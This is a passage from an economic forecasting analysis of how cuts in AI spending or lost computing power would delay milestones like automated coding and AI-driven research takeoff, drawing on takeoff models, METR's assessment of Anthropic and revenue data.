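| | Revenue stays on schedule | Revenue depends on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Software unaffected | 0.3 | 0.5 |
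| Software depends only on experiment compute | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The 2.6-year delay applies only to distant milestones. About half of the shortfall in effective compute builds up in the first two years, and most of the rest takes another four.

Nobody has a good estimate of *m*. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year in 2025. If its computing power grew fourfold and its software efficiency threefold, its effective compute grew 12-fold, which puts *m* at about 0.93. At that value, losing half of its funding would delay later milestones by almost five years instead of four months, if software progress were unaffected. But much of Anthropic's growth probably came from customers discovering what AI could already do or switching from competitors. Anthropic would not lose that revenue just because its next model was a little worse than planned, so *m* is probably well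 below 0.93.

A developer whose revenue is growing that fast can also replace lost funding by spending a larger share of revenue on computing power, or it can try to earn more from the models it has. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post written in response to the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that a bear market would push AI companies to seek more revenue from their models. They would move staff to products such as customer-service agents and away from building an AI researcher, which brings in no money until it is finished. In the equations, this raises *k* but slows the growth of software efficiency. The company would be more likely to survive, but it would still reach its milestones later.

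### How existing models set investment

Forecasting models that include investment usually don't work this way. The best known is the Full Takeoff Model, from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to 100%.

Investment in the model follows a rule with two stages. At first, it grows at about its historical pace. When AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, companies and governments "wake up" to its potential and investment speeds up:

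- World spending on AI computing power doubles about every three years.
- The share of that computing power used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.
- Spending on hardware research grows about 17% a year, up from about 4%.
- The human labor that goes into software research grows about 25% a year, up from about 20%.

Davidson based these rates on precedents such as the growth of the chip industry, wartime munitions production and American defense and space research after the Second World War. The model also limits the largest training run to about 1% of world GDP.

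Revenue appears only indirectly in Davidson's model. As AI automates more work, the world economy grows faster, and spending on training grows with it. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Davidson notes that investment could come from reinvested revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, but does not model either in detail, so the model can't represent AI companies running out of money. Studying a funding cut therefore requires entering lower spending by hand, and the result omits most of the feedback among revenue, capability and investment.

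The rule has also proved too cautious. Doubling every three years is growth of 26% a year, but the big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year.

In Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides every year how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, AI research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Building computing capacity too quickly raises its cost, so the planner spreads construction over time.

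Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, thinks it handles the reinvestment of money from AI better than earlier takeoff models do (*Comments from Ryan*). But *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 alone is $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of their work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would be worth trillions.

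Potlogea and Ho tried to bring the figure closer to actual investment. They first assumed that investors capture only part of the benefits of AI research, which hardly changed it. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, the figure fell to about 15% of world output, still many times the actual level.

A 2025 Epoch AI article calls the model's prediction of huge initial investment dubious, and Epoch AI's own announcement of the model lists it among the unrealistic results. One reason the announcement gives is that the model lets software replace workers in every task, although physical work would also need robots. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They can't say which missing factor explains the gap between predicted and actual investment, but they still take the result as some evidence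 that the world invests too little in AI.

For estimating the effect of a spending cut, the planner in *GATE* is a bigger problem than the $25 trillion figure. The planner owns the whole world's output, so it can invest in AI for years before AI earns anything. The model has no lenders who want their money back and no competitors who force prices down, though *GATE* lists the lack of competing firms among its limitations. A funding crisis can therefore happen only if the planner revises its view of AI.

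In an optional part of the model, the planner starts with several theories about how much computing power automation requires, and drops those that turn out to be wrong as training runs get larger. If AI automates less than expected, the planner invests less. This resembles a crash caused by disappointing products, except that the planner never panics or goes bankrupt.

### Why investors scale up in steps

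In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho call GATE's prediction dubious and argue that real investors are much more cautious than GATE's planner. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data center cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much computing power would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, or $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

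Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to scale up in steps. They might pay for ten times as much computing power, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and use the returns to decide on the next step. A mistake at any step costs far less than a failed thousandfold expansion.

Edelman and Ho define lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, and estimate that it gets longer as a developer invests more in computing power.

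| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

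A cloud company can provide hundreds of chips within days, but Meta needed about six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its clusters. Upgrading a chip factory means waiting 12 to 18 months for new machines, most of them from the Dutch company ASML, and then getting them to work reliably. A new factory takes around three years to build, and permits and planning can add several more years.

Edelman and Ho use these figures to estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, so OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth of computing hardware around 2035 instead of 2030. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which adds less than two years to the lead time of the last project. The total delay is longer because investors have to wait at every step.

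Colossus is a counterexample, because xAI built its first phase, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Edelman and Ho concede that developers could save time by applying for permits before they have the money, and that governments could speed up projects. Better tests might also let investors judge a model's value before it goes on sale. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, but they still expect a slowdown.

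That slowdown had not happened by 2026. Edelman and Ho started from the 2.2-fold growth in OpenAI's spending on computing power in the year to mid-2025, and that growth sped up to roughly threefold in 2026. Meta's Hyperion data center, which the two expected in late 2029 or 2030, now looks likely to be running at a large scale by January 2028. Anthropic's deal with xAI also showed that companies can rent computing power at a much larger scale than the table suggests, although renting adds no chips to the world's total.

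The main reason seems to be that companies stopped waiting for revenue from one investment before making the next. Alphabet has reserved factory capacity through 2032, long before it can know what the chips will earn. Construction still takes years, but a company can keep growing if it orders the next data center before the last one has paid off, though it also stands to lose more if the revenue doesn't come.

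OpenAI's later plans fit the argument better. It told investors that its data centers would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year before then. In mid-2025, OpenAI's hardware was worth slightly more than its yearly spending on computing power. If that ratio holds and spending grows 65% a year, as its July 2026 plan implies, it will have $1 trillion of hardware around 2032, between Edelman and Ho's two dates.

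### Can AI revenue pay for the spending?

AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic's monthly revenue, annualized, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI calls even Anthropic's slower growth in 2025 the fastest for any company of its size. Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, at 58% of revenue, implies quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, which is slower growth than in the spring but still very fast.

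OpenAI's revenue would have to almost double every year for five years to reach the $350 billion it projects for 2030, and until then it depends on investors.

These revenues are still small compared with the roughly $1 trillion a year the world spends on AI chips and data centers. Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue would double-count the part that Anthropic and OpenAI pay them. The cloud companies' older businesses have funded most of the spending so far. That spending now takes up most of their operating profits, which is why their free cash flow has fallen sharply.

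Investors have started to object to rising capital spending. Channel Dive reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 7% after it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to $195–205 billion, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82% to $24.8 billion a quarter. At that rate, a year of cloud revenue would equal about half of the forecast spending. Alphabet said that demand still exceeded its capacity.

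The most widely quoted estimate of the gap is from the research firm Gartner (2026), which calculated in October that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). The capital spending alone is about $7 trillion. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) splits this into nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the next four years.

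On Gartner's terms, $3.6 trillion of revenue would support only about $3 trillion of capital spending. The companies will have spent almost a third of that by the end of 2026. That would leave about $500 billion a year from 2027 through 2030, close to the halved-spending scenario.

But the test is very strict because it counts revenue only through 2030. Chips bought in 2029 or 2030 will keep earning revenue for years afterward. Suppose capital spending grows 17% a year, enough to reach Gartner's $7 trillion, and each year's purchases earn steady revenue for six years. By the end of 2030, those purchases would together have earned only about 37% of their lifetime revenue. Gartner's $3.6 trillion is 42% of what it says the owners need. Timing could therefore explain much of the gap, although some of the $3.6 trillion will come from chips bought before 2026. The investment would still be risky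 because the owners would depend on revenue from aging chips in the early 2030s, when newer ones will be much cheaper to run.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending to infer how much they must expect to gain from it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the paper estimates $1.09 trillion for 2027. In its model, a company invests until the last dollar breaks even. The amount of capital the company wants is then proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment can be used to infer how large a jump in productivity the company expects.

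Productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending estimated for 2027. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance per year over two years. The American economy grows by an additional 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, depending on how many of these jumps occur.

This is evidence about what companies expect, and companies can be wrong. They may also invest for reasons that the model leaves out. For example, if each company spends mainly because it fears falling behind the others, the industry could invest far more than it will earn back.

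Some customers have become more careful. MacCarthy and Klaus note that businesses are moving from expensive frontier models to open-weight ones, and that Goldman Sachs has barred employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools. They also cite the Bank of England, which reported that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. They attribute the November crash mostly to investors realizing that AI companies had overinvested.

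Even so, money was available after the crash. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors seem to distinguish between companies with fast-growing revenue and companies that own expensive data centers. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 17% in the week after Gartner published its estimate but had partly recovered by mid-November.

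### Would a near miss cost most of a decade?

If investors lose patience shortly before AI companies reach a milestone, the milestone might come much later. A critic of the AI 2027 scenario argued in 2025 that a superhuman coder might arrive by 2027 if the growth rates of the time were enough to produce one by then. But if it would take until 2028, the critic wrote, the money could run out first, and artificial general intelligence might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later.

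The critic's main reason was that investors ultimately want profit. They tolerate losses while a company grows, but not on this scale. OpenAI forecast a research budget of $183 billion for 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in business software companies worldwide in 2024. The critic doubted that OpenAI's investors believed in artificial general intelligence, and so thought that being close to it would not persuade them to pay for more research.

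Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, was very skeptical that the cliff would be so steep. He expects that if AI comes close to the milestone in 2027, it will already be generating more revenue, and investment will continue even if it grows somewhat more slowly.

The delay depends on how much progress slows when funding stops growing. Suppose funding grows until a milestone is one year away at full speed, then stays flat, so that computing power grows only 1.3-fold a year. The last year of progress would take a year and a half if software were unaffected, and three and a half years if software slowed in proportion. For the milestone to slip from 2028 to 2035, that last year of progress would have to take eight years, so progress would have to fall to an eighth of its old speed. Flat spending wouldn't slow it that much under either assumption about software. Spending would have to fall so far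 that computing power almost stopped growing, and software would have to slow down with it.

The delay is also shorter if the milestone was close when progress slowed. Even at an eighth of the old speed, a milestone that was one month away would arrive seven months late, so a narrow miss would not delay it by most of a decade.

Events since 2025 mostly support Lifland. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied even though its models still can't do everything its programmers do, so AI can earn a great deal before it reaches the milestone. Anthropic's share sale also shows that venture capital was the wrong limit, because public stock markets can provide far more money. But the critic was right that revenue isn't profit, as Anthropic and OpenAI are still losing money.

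A sharp drop in one company's funding need not cause a similar drop across the AI industry. A reply to *Finance and AI Timelines* points out that Google was at or near the front of the AI race in 2025 while making large profits from other products. If startups ran out of money, frontier research could continue inside such companies, or the American and Chinese governments might pay for it to avoid losing the race. A bankrupt developer's chips would still work, and its researchers could find other jobs. Total research spending might still fall sharply, because the surviving companies would face less competition.

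How steep the cliff is also depends on how early a technology starts to earn revenue. An AI system that writes 95% of a company's code saves most of the cost of writing it, so it can earn revenue long before it becomes an Automated Coder. A self-driving truck that still needs a person at the wheel saves almost nothing, so investors have to keep funding it until it can drive without one.

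## What changes once AI does much of the AI research?

An Automated Coder would let its developer add a great deal of research labor without hiring anyone. But the Automated Coder and its experiments would both run on the developer's chips. After a spending cut, the extra AI labor could make up for some of the lost experiments, but the developer would also have fewer chips to run the AI on. An early enough cut would also delay the Automated Coder itself, along with all the progress it would have sped up.

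Once AI does much of the AI research, better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Forecasters call the period of rapid progress that might follow "takeoff". How much a spending cut would slow this feedback loop depends on how far the loop can run without new chips.

### More researchers, same chips

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* both treat research as a long list of tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the research input in these older models depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, the compute used to run the AI, and the compute used for experiments. An ideas production function then turns research into software efficiency, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more tasks.

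The speed of this loop depends on how well extra labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas function, adding labor can increase research output without limit, even with a fixed number of chips. For example, if γ, the exponent on experiment compute, is 0.5, a hundred times as much labor produces ten times as much research on the same chips.

A more general function lets the elasticity of substitution differ from 1:

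R = [γ × C^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is the research input, *C* is experiment compute and *L* is labor, whether human or AI. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 1 ÷ (1−ρ). If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the labor term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. *R* can then never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × *C*, however many AI researchers the developer runs. The table shows how much *R* grows as *L* rises from 1 and *C* stays at 1, with γ set to 0.5.

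| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows are Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from the same four companies, so the available data hardly narrow the range. Small differences in elasticity can also matter a lot. At an elasticity of 0.83, computing power eventually limits research, but labor can still speed it up 32-fold, which would be enough for a dramatic takeoff.

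Josephson expects computing power to limit takeoff if the most important new methods show their value only in large runs. AI researchers might then have thousands of promising ideas and no way to tell which ones work.

The strongest reply is that AI could get better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. More coders carry out experiments faster, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Better taste therefore has much the same effect as more experiment compute, and limits on what extra labor can do don't apply to it.

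Takeoff also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research labor, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the ideas production function, with a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of software efficiency *A* is then proportional to:

A^(λ × (1−γ) − β)

If the exponent is positive, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates without new chips. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.5, this requires a β below 0.5. Earlier calculations that gave staff and experiments equal weight implied a β of about 0.6, so progress would slow slightly, with the growth rate about 20% lower after a tenfold software gain. If AI researchers became better as well as more numerous, progress could easily accelerate. But if the elasticity is below 1, extra labor eventually stops helping, and only better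 taste or more chips can keep progress accelerating.

The two equations give different results for a large increase in AI labor, but the same result for a loss of chips once AI does all the labor. A developer that loses half of its chips can then run half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers, so the research input halves in both equations. When people did the work, the same loss reduced the research input by only 29% in the Cobb-Douglas case, because the number of researchers stayed the same. Automation therefore makes research more dependent on computing power, even if it also makes research much faster.

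### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the developer no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. One milestone along the way is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

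The model uses a projection of computing power that allows for growth in chips, investment, energy and research staff to slow in the near future. That would slow AI progress, while AI's help with research speeds it up. In most simulations, most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software, so slower growth in computing power does not stop progress by itself. But during takeoff, automating more coding helps less and less because the developer runs short of computing power for experiments.

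Some simulated takeoffs finish in a few months, while others stall until more chips arrive. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. A spending cut would delay progress most in the simulations that stall, since they need new chips to continue.

The model's dates have moved a great deal. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had expected.

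The forecast was fragile because it relied on time horizons. In February, METR pointed out that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Any estimate of how long a spending cut would delay that milestone would be just as sensitive to this parameter, because a cut has much more time to take effect before 2049 than before 2028.

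In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to this weakness by adding two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of this method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, and assumed that the excess doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

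The starting point is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, and people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The three forecasters' overall judgments in August were also far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
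|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that developers move as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for laws that would slow AI down. The model's projections of computing power dated from the previous December, and Brendan Halstead had since come to expect more investment.

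### A tenfold loss of computing power

A 2026 post on LessWrong uses a modified AI Futures Model to estimate how much a loss of chips would slow takeoff. If a developer lost 90% of its R&D compute and spread the loss evenly over training, experiments and the chips that run AI researchers, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The slowdown factor compares two scenarios that begin when AI reaches a certain milestone. In the first, computing power and human labor stop growing. In the second, computing power drops to a tenth and then stops growing. The factor is how much longer AI takes to reach the next milestone in the second scenario. Halted spending resembles the first scenario because a developer keeps the chips it has. A tenfold cut in computing power would take something more drastic, such as a law that shut down most data centers.

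The post's main change to the model is in how it treats computing power that a developer has already used. Most takeoff models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by today's software efficiency. This works badly when a developer suddenly loses chips. If the modeler divides accumulated compute by ten, the developer's best AI model becomes ten times worse, although the developer still has it and can keep using and improving it. If the modeler leaves accumulated compute alone, the slowdown looks too mild, because every new method is treated as improving all the developer's past calculations, including those done years before anyone discovered the method.

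Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute at a software efficiency of 1, and its methods then become three times as efficient. The old formula raises effective compute to 300 before any new training. In the modified model, effective compute stays at 100 until the developer trains again, and each new unit of training then adds 3. After the cut, the developer can train only a tenth as fast, so better methods raise its effective compute more slowly.

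The stored copy of the post has lost its formulas, but its verbal steps are enough to reconstruct them. With *E* for effective compute, *T* for the speed of training in calculations per year, and *A* for software efficiency as before, the two basic equations are:

dE/dt = T × A

growth rate of A = R ÷ A^β

Dividing the first equation by *E* gives the growth rate of effective compute:

g = T × A ÷ E

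A *k*-fold cut divides *T* by *k*, so *g* immediately falls *k*-fold as well. It then recovers, because software keeps improving faster than effective compute grows. If *n* is the growth rate of software and *T* stays constant after the cut, *g* follows the logistic equation:

dg/dt = g × (n − g)

It rises until effective compute grows as fast as software. If *n* stays constant, half of the gap between the two growth rates closes by the time effective compute doubles, and 90% by the time it grows tenfold. So a cut slows the first improvements after it more than later ones.

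The cut also slows research in two ways. First, if computing power falls by a factor of k, research effort falls by a factor of k^η, where η is the elasticity of research effort with respect to computing power. Second, a developer with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, and ideas become harder to find as software improves.

How much better the software has to be follows from the equation for *g*, which can be rearranged as A = g × E ÷ T. If *N* is the slowdown factor, then at the same *E* the developer that lost chips has *g* lower by a factor of *N* and *T* lower by a factor of *k*. Its software efficiency is therefore k ÷ N times as high, which makes new ideas harder to find by a factor of (k ÷ N)^β. Multiplying the two effects gives:

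N = k^η × (k ÷ N)^β

and solving for *N* gives:

N = k^((η + β) ÷ (1 + β))

With *k* at 10, η at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the exponent is 1.4 ÷ 1.8, or 0.78, and *N* is 6.0. This is the product of a factor of 4.0 from the direct loss of research effort and a factor of 1.5 from ideas getting harder to find. If ideas didn't get harder to find, *N* would be just the direct loss, k^η, or 4.0. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, software could hardly improve and the slowdown would approach the full factor of ten.

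The next table shows the result of a tenfold cut for other values. The elasticities run from 0.25 to 0.75, the range that seemed to fit the evidence on software progress.

| How fast ideas get harder (β) | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

This range of about 3 to 8 is close to the post's interval, although most of the post's uncertainty is about how fast software is improving today. The other important parameter, the elasticity, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

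Losing fewer chips would slow progress much less. With the values that gave a factor of six, a developer that lost half its chips would progress 1.7 times slower. Losing a quarter, about as many as would fail in three years at 9% a year, would make progress 1.25 times slower.

In the simulations, the slowdown factor hardly depends on how capable AI is when the cut comes, ranging from 5.2 to about 6 when the other parameters are at their medians. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median factor is about 5, because people still do more of the research and keep working without the lost chips. The formula's constant elasticity is also less realistic at that stage.

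The true slowdown could be larger, because the model treats all of AI development as one continuous training run. In reality, a developer may have to restart training from scratch to use a new design, and that would take ten times as long with a tenth of the chips.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a simpler equation for takeoff:

speed of capability progress = φ × (research compute)^0.5

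Here φ rises as AI gets better at research, and reaches ten times its starting value by the end of takeoff. A tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of √10, or 3.2, at every level of capability. The LessWrong formula gives the same factor when η is 0.5 and β is zero, because Gan's equation has no term for ideas getting harder to find. With the same η and a β of 0.8, the factor is 5.3, so the missing term accounts for much of the difference between the two estimates. Gan chose the square root for illustration and did not estimate it from data.

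### How much does AI already speed up research?

The best evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed relies on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

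METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but a smaller share of the acceleration in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company credited the gains it could identify to human researchers.

A large speed-up in one part of the work produces a much smaller one overall. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier assessment, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labor, labor is only one input to software progress, and software is only part of AI progress. If AI had nearly doubled the pace by autumn, it must have sped up engineering far more or begun to help with much more than engineering.

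In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. The paper uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

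Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation, because experiments also use R&D compute. If more experiments produced half of the acceleration, a developer that could no longer expand its computing power after a spending cut would lose much of the acceleration, even if its AI systems kept getting better at research.

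Data on how developers allocate their computing power could help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this allocation and how much of their research AI performs.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a slump, because Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year at the time, and a shortage of experiments would be hard to see during such rapid growth.

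According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. METR had separately criticized the company's earlier risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July.

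Other developers may be getting less help from AI. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the speed-up at Google DeepMind was much smaller than at its competitors, because its models were worse at coding and AI research. But it adds that Google DeepMind's staff may have been using Anthropic's models, which would make the speed-up larger.

A developer whose progress is not accelerating could still depend heavily on AI's help, because the amount of research needed to keep progress steady keeps growing. Losing chips would slow that developer down too.

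METR's assessment immediately changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast was a less than 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All of them now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

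The new dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher vary with the method:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much AI speeds up research labor | Mid-2028 |

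The methods are not independent, since several use data from Anthropic. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, although METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3-fold. If AI accounts for only half of a doubling, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, its contribution is about 1.4-fold, not 1.7-fold. The forecasters published quickly, warned that their modeling might contain errors, and have not worked out why the model missed the acceleration. The dates are less certain than their precision suggests, but it is now reasonable to ask whether a spending cut could still come in time to affect the milestone.

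### When the cut comes

An investment cut can't delay a milestone that AI reaches before the cut reduces the number of working chips. If a company decided in early 2027 to stop buying chips, those already on order would keep arriving for months, perhaps for a year, so the decision would come too late to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher expected in mid-2027. If the Automated Coder arrived in January 2030, Lifland's August median, the same decision could slow progress for about two years before AI could do all the coding.

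An investment cut just before the Automated Coder arrives could delay every later milestone as well. If the Automated Coder is six months away at full speed and the cut slows progress to a third of that speed, it will take 18 months to arrive, a year longer than without the cut. Every later milestone will also be at least a year late, because the faster research that leads to it will start a year late.

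Once takeoff has begun, a cut in investment can only lengthen the part that remains. Gan's equation shows how quickly the effect fades. In Gan's main scenario, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives 18 months after the Automated Coder, and computing power doubles every six months. The table applies the equation to two kinds of shortage and gives the resulting delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in months.

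| When the shortage begins | Computing power stops growing | Computing power falls tenfold, then stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| At the Automated Coder | 14 | 82 |
| 9 months later | 3 | 28 |
| 15 months later | 0.3 | 7 |
| 18 months later | 0 | 0 |

The first column corresponds to a halt in spending with no chip failures and no orders still on the way. Even such a halt would cause a delay of only three months if it began halfway through takeoff, because by then AI is already speeding up its own research and new chips add little in the short time that remains. Only the loss of working chips would still cause a long delay.

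A commenter on the LessWrong post found a similar pattern when modeling attacks on data centers and the chip supply chain. In the model, an early attack that removed 90% of the leading developer's present and future computing power delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The delay shrank to six months as the attack moved closer to the date when the developer would otherwise have finished training a superintelligence.

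A slower takeoff would leave far more time for a spending cut to matter. Gan also considers a 36-month takeoff. If computing power stopped growing when the Automated Coder arrived, the last milestone would come about seven years late by the same equation, instead of 14 months, because a longer takeoff relies much more on the chips that developers would have added during it.

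## How much delay would a three-year spending slowdown cause, and would it be made up?

If AI spending stayed flat for three years and computing power then grew as fast as before, later milestones would arrive 8 to 18 months late. If spending halted for three years, they would arrive 16 months to three years late. The lower figures apply if software keeps improving at its old pace, and the higher ones apply if its progress slows in proportion to computing power.

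The table gives the delay in years for milestones that developers would reach only after the slowdown. The numbers are original arithmetic based on the reference case, not published estimates, and they don't account for chip retirements or any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Three years of | Software unaffected | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Halved spending | 0.9 | 2.0 |
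| Halted spending | 1.4 | 3.0 |

If spending stays flat for three years, the installed stock grows to 4.1 times its starting size, compared with 15.6 times in the reference case. If software progress is unaffected, software improves 27-fold in both cases, so effective compute grows 111-fold instead of 422-fold. That is a 3.8-fold shortfall, or 0.58 orders of magnitude. Once growth recovers, effective compute gains 0.88 orders of magnitude a year, so the delay is 0.58 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.7 years. Effective compute reaches the 1,000-fold milestone after 4.1 years instead of 3.4.

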